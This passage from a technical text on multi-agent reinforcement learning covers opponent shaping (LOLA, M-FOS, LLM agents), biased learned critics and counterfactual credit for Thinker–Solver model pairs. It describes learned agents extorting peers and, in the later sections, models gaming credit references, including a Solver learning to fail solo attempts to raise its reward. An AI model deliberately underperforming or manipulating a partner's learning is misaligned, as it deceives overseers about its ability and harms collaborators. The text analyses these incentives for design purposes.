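An agent can also gain by influencing what its peers learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method, LOLA, in which an agent anticipates the other agent's next update. Let $V_1$ and $V_2$ be the two agents' expected returns and $\eta$ the second agent's step size. An ordinary learner raises $V_1(\theta_1,\theta_2)$. A LOLA agent raises

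$$V_1\big(\theta_1,\;\theta_2+\eta\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2\big),$$

which is its return after the other agent has learned. To first order, this adds the following term to its gradient:

$$\eta\,\big(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1\big)^{\!\top}\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2.$$

The first factor measures how a change in the other agent's policy would affect the LOLA agent's return. The second measures how the LOLA agent's policy affects the direction in which the other agent learns. The second factor is zero if the LOLA agent raises or lowers the other agent's reward by the same amount whatever the other agent does, so the LOLA agent can shape the other agent's learning only by changing which of that agent's actions earn the most reward.

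An admissible baseline doesn't protect the peer, because it leaves the peer's expected update unchanged, and this update is what the shaping agent exploits.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gives each agent −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) presents M-FOS, a later method that plans over many of the other agent's updates instead of one.

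| Pair of agents | First agent's average reward | Second agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary learners | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and an ordinary learner | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| Two LOLA agents | −1.04 | −1.04 |
| M-FOS and an ordinary learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |

LOLA benefited both agents, even when only one of them used it. M-FOS exploited its partner, which would have done better by always defecting. M-FOS first rewarded cooperation by copying the partner's last move. Once the partner cooperated often enough, M-FOS switched between extortion and defection.

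Looking further ahead doesn't always increase an agent's reward. An agent that anticipated a LOLA agent's update received −1.17 against it, less than the −1.04 that LOLA agents received against each other. LOLA also needs the other agent's parameters or an estimate of them. In the coin game, LOLA agents picked up their own colour about 80% of the time with the exact parameters and about 60% with estimates.

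Language models can shape each other's learning too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained copies of a 2-billion-parameter model on simple games. The ordinary learner updated after every 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after 100 and trained on its total reward over that period. That total therefore included the effects of the shaper's actions on what the other model learned.

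In the prisoner's dilemma, two ordinary learners earned 1.00 each, while a shaper earned 3.96 and its opponent 0.10. In matching pennies, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the shaper earned 0.99 out of a possible 1. Making rewards relative therefore doesn't prevent shaping. In the stag hunt, the shaper raised both models' average reward from 1.30 to 3.96, because it did best when its partner also learned to hunt stag. Giving a model the extra information about past play did not produce these effects by itself. The experiments used one small model and games with two actions, so they don't show how well shaping works in richer tasks.

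When peers serve as the reference, an agent could also lower it through shaping, by teaching them a bad policy. Freezing the peers' parameters prevents this, as long as they don't also adapt during an episode. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) studied agents that do adapt, by inferring from the first rounds how the other agent plays. Because these agents respond within the same episode, an ordinary update credits the other agent for causing the response. When the researchers froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learned to extort it.

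When two extorting agents then trained against each other, both became more cooperative. Weis and colleagues obtained the same result without separate training stages by having agents play half their games against each other and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies. Agents learned to defect if they trained only against each other or were told which opponent they faced, because in both cases they didn't have to learn to adapt during play.

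Earlier, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, had derived an unbiased gradient that accounts for other agents' learning without the second derivatives that LOLA requires. Another approach, Advantage Alignment, changes the advantage instead. According to *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026), each agent $i$ uses

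$$A_i^*(t)=A_i(t)+\beta\gamma\sum_{j\ne i}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_i(k)\Big)A_j(t),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the shaping. The inner sum is positive if things have gone better than expected for the agent so far, and the agent then favours actions that help the others. If things have gone worse, it favours actions that hurt them. Suppose an action has an advantage of +1 for the agent and −1 for its only peer, with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both 1. If the agent's past advantages sum to +2, the adjusted advantage is $1-2=-1$, and if they sum to −2 it is $1+2=3$. Subtracting a peer's reward puts a fixed negative weight on the peer, whereas here the weight depends on how the interaction has gone.

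### Learned critics

A critic learns from earlier episodes, so its forecasts also come from an agent's past. Using a forecast as a state-value baseline adds no bias, but using it in other ways can.

Many methods replace part of the return with the critic's forecast for the next state, so the update uses $R_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$. The action affects the next state, so the agent can gain by reaching states that the critic overrates. Suppose a robot chooses between two corridors. The left one is worth 5 but the critic rates it at 8, while the right one is worth 6 and the critic rates it correctly. The robot learns to go left. If the critic keeps learning from what happens there, its rating falls towards 5 and the robot can correct its choice. A frozen critic would keep rewarding the mistake. Using actual rewards for more steps before relying on the forecast reduces the bias but adds noise.

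A designer might also subtract the forecast from the reward, to reward an agent for beating expectations. Suppose the agent first chooses a room and then does a task there. In the good room the critic predicts 10 and the agent earns 10. In the poor room it predicts 2 and the agent earns 3. After subtraction, the agent gets 0 in the good room and 1 in the poor one, so it learns to choose the poor room. The forecast is a valid baseline for what the agent does inside the room, but not for its choice of room. The later averages in Castellini and colleagues' method caused the same kind of error.

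The remedy is to add the forecast for the next state whenever the current one is subtracted. Over an episode of $T$ steps, these adjustments sum to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\big)=\gamma^TV(s_T)-V(s_0).$$

If the critic doesn't change during the episode and the forecast at the end is zero, only the starting forecast remains, and the agent can't affect it. In the example, without discounting, the two rooms are now worth 10 and 3, each minus the same constant, so the agent chooses the good room.

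### A partner's solo performance

Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization credits the Thinker with the joint score minus a reference, the Solver's solo score. Because the Solver is also learning, the Thinker may affect this reference over many updates, though it can't within one. Suppose the pair answers 80% of problems correctly and the Solver alone answers 50%, so the Thinker's average credit is 0.3. If the Solver comes to depend on the Thinker and its solo score falls to 20%, the Thinker's credit doubles to 0.6 even though the pair still answers 80% correctly.

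An ordinary update doesn't reward the Thinker for causing this dependence, but choosing among Thinkers by their average credit would. The method already gives some protection because it also rewards the Solver for its solo results. A designer can also take the solo scores from a frozen copy of the Solver, but the copy becomes a less accurate reference as the Solver in the team changes. Selecting pairs by their joint score avoids the problem without a frozen copy.

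A Solver trained on the joint score minus its own solo score would have a more direct incentive to game the reference. If training also updated the Solver on its solo attempts, it would learn to fail them, because each failure would raise its reward.

The reference needs more care when several models work in sequence and each reads everything the earlier ones have written, as in the general version that Li and colleagues define. To find out how a team of three would do without its first model, the designer has to rerun the other two. Reusing the second model's recorded text would make the reference depend on the first model's work, which the second model read before writing. The first model could then gain by leading the second to write notes that are useless on their own.

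Solo scores are also a poor measure of how well a model collaborates. *Compositional RL* (2026) compares models after different kinds of training, alone and in collaboration. One method, Collaborative RAFT, gave an average solo score of 0.524, almost equal to the 0.526 of models trained with GRPO to work alone. In collaboration, Collaborative RAFT ranked last or second to last under all three ways of combining the models' work. Changing only the prompt gave a solo score of 0.498, close to the untrained model's 0.484, but ranked best or second-best of the five baseline methods under two of those three ways.

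These comparisons are between training methods, so they don't show how well a solo attempt reveals a particular problem's difficulty, which a baseline needs to reflect. But they are evidence against using solo scores to choose teammates or set a team's target.
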